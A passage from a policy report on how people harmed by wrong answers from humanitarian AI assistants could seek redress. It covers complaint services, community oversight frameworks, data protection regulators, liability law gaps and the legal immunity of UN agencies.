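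ReliefWatch had no power to punish anyone. Its designers started with the idea of an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against an organisation, but Bryant reports that they came to see strong enforcement as unrealistic for a voluntary service. In the summer of 2019 they merged ReliefWatch with a similar project, Loop, to form Talk to Loop. Publicity alone evidently doesn't make agencies answer, since Talk to Loop's callers in Somalia received replies to only 5% of their open feedback in one month.

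A similar service for assistants could get its powers from grant agreements, without waiting for a new law. Donors could require every organisation they fund to hand over the relevant conversation if the user agrees, reply within two weeks, and correct the error or pay compensation if the complaint is sound. The service would need nurses, agronomists and speakers of the users' languages. If ten organisations each generated 100 complaints a month, and each complaint took an hour, six or seven full-time staff could handle them. Sharing one service would cost far less than setting up a separate one for each organisation.

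CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication with people in crises, wants users involved much earlier. In *Community-in-the-loop*, its director, McElhinney, points out that the "human in the loop" may be just a technical adviser at headquarters. She wants people affected by crises to help design and oversee the systems, and to help decide what AI must never do. She also wants them to have a right to know when they are dealing with AI, and clear ways to reach a human reviewer and seek redress. CDAC is developing guidance called the SAFE AI Framework with the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory. Refugees in Kenya's Kakuma camp helped shape the framework's foundations.

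McElhinney argues against setting up separate complaint systems for AI while budgets are shrinking. This is sensible, because a farmer shouldn't have to work out whether software caused a problem before choosing which number to call. But Maubert and colleagues found that existing hotlines mostly deal with problems like late deliveries, and rarely with disputes about data. An agency could keep the familiar number and train staff to save the conversation and send it to someone who can investigate.

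CLEAR Global has also written a guide to help communities question organisations about technology. It is an early version based on practitioners' views, and its makers plan to develop it further. A village committee could use it before an organisation introduces an assistant, when it is easiest to ask who will pay for any harm its mistakes cause.

### Regulators and courts

Data protection regulators can help if an organisation leaks or misuses a user's conversation. European law covers organisations based in the EU even when they process data elsewhere. Kenya's data commissioner can order compensation. A regulator's independence matters most when the government runs the assistant. Human Rights Watch criticised a draft law in Jordan under which a minister would chair the board that investigates data complaints, including those against the government.

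Data protection law does not usually cover a wrong urea rate, however, and other laws have gaps. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 excludes free services, so it would seem not to cover most farm assistants. Sandvik and Lidén noted in 2023 that the EU was considering a law on liability for damage caused by AI, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Sandvik and Lidén also doubt that general laws can strike the right balance in emergencies, and observe that many aid workers distrust regulation.

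A farmer who sued would generally have to prove that the organisation owed her a duty of care, that it was careless and that its advice caused her loss. If she had phoned the service, she might have no record of what it told her. If 500 farmers had each lost $100, a joint claim for $50,000 might be worth a lawyer's time, but only the organisation would know who they all were. A duty to warn everyone who received a dangerous answer would therefore also make lawsuits more practical.

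### The immunity of UN agencies

People who use a UN agency's assistant face a further obstacle, because a 1946 treaty makes the UN immune from every form of legal process unless it waives its immunity. A Rohingya refugee could not normally sue UNHCR in a Bangladeshi court over the data it shared. Digital Green, Jacaranda Health and GiveDirectly are ordinary nonprofits and don't have this protection.

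The same treaty requires the UN to provide another way to settle private claims, but victims can't easily enforce this. In 2010, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed nearly 10,000 people. The UN rejected the victims' claims, and in 2016 a US appeals court upheld its immunity. The UN later apologised and promised help, but raised only a small part of the money it sought. The victims never got a hearing, so a claim over a lost bean crop is very unlikely to get one.

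Immunity also protects the people these agencies serve. Without it, a hostile government could use its courts to seize refugees' files or shut down a clinic. Ending immunity altogether could therefore put users in more danger than a bad answer from an assistant would. The ICRC relies on similar protection under its agreements with individual governments.

A narrower promise would avoid this. Before a UN agency launches an assistant, it could agree to accept an outside panel's decisions on claims about wrong answers, up to a fixed amount per person. It would keep its immunity in everything else.
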